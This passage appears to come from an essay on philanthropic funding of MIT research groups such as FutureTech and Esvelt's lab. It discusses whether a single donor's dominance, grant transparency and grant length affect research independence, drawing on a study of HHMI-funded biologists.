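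One defence of this funding is that in 2019 the alternative was often no funding at all. Few agencies then had a programme for measuring algorithmic progress or for finding unknown viruses in sewage. A funder may dominate a neglected field only because it came first. The OpenAI Foundation, the British government and Schmidt Sciences now fund related subjects, and Open Philanthropy's early grants may have helped attract them by showing that the work was possible.

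Open Philanthropy also published the amount of each direct award, so anyone could add them up and criticise the total. FutureTech's corporate sponsors have attracted no such criticism, perhaps because outsiders can't tell whether IBM gave it $50,000 or $5 million. Holding the more open donor to a higher standard than the others would be perverse. But the funder publishes less about the reasons for its grants than it once did, and those reasons would help outsiders judge its influence more than the amounts do.

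MIT also provides some protection. It keeps authority over hiring and academic direction when it accepts a gift, and tenure means that Esvelt can displease any donor without losing his job. The protection is weak for anyone who isn't a professor. FutureTech's research staff have academic freedom in that nobody may censor their papers, but their contracts still end when the funding runs out.

Research on other sciences suggests that the terms of funding matter as well as its source. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) studied biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a very rich private funder that backs people rather than projects, funds them for long periods and tolerates early failure. Its investigators published many more highly cited papers than similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants, but also more papers that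 hardly anyone cited, so they seem to have taken bigger risks.

The institute chose its investigators for their promise, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the money from the institute's skill at picking talented people. American biologists could also turn to a huge government agency if the institute dropped them, but most people working on catastrophic risks have no equivalent. The study therefore supports long, flexible grants more than it supports relying on a single donor. FutureTech's four-year award and later gift come fairly close to the long, flexible model. Esvelt's first two grants lasted two years each, which left little time to fail at something and try again.
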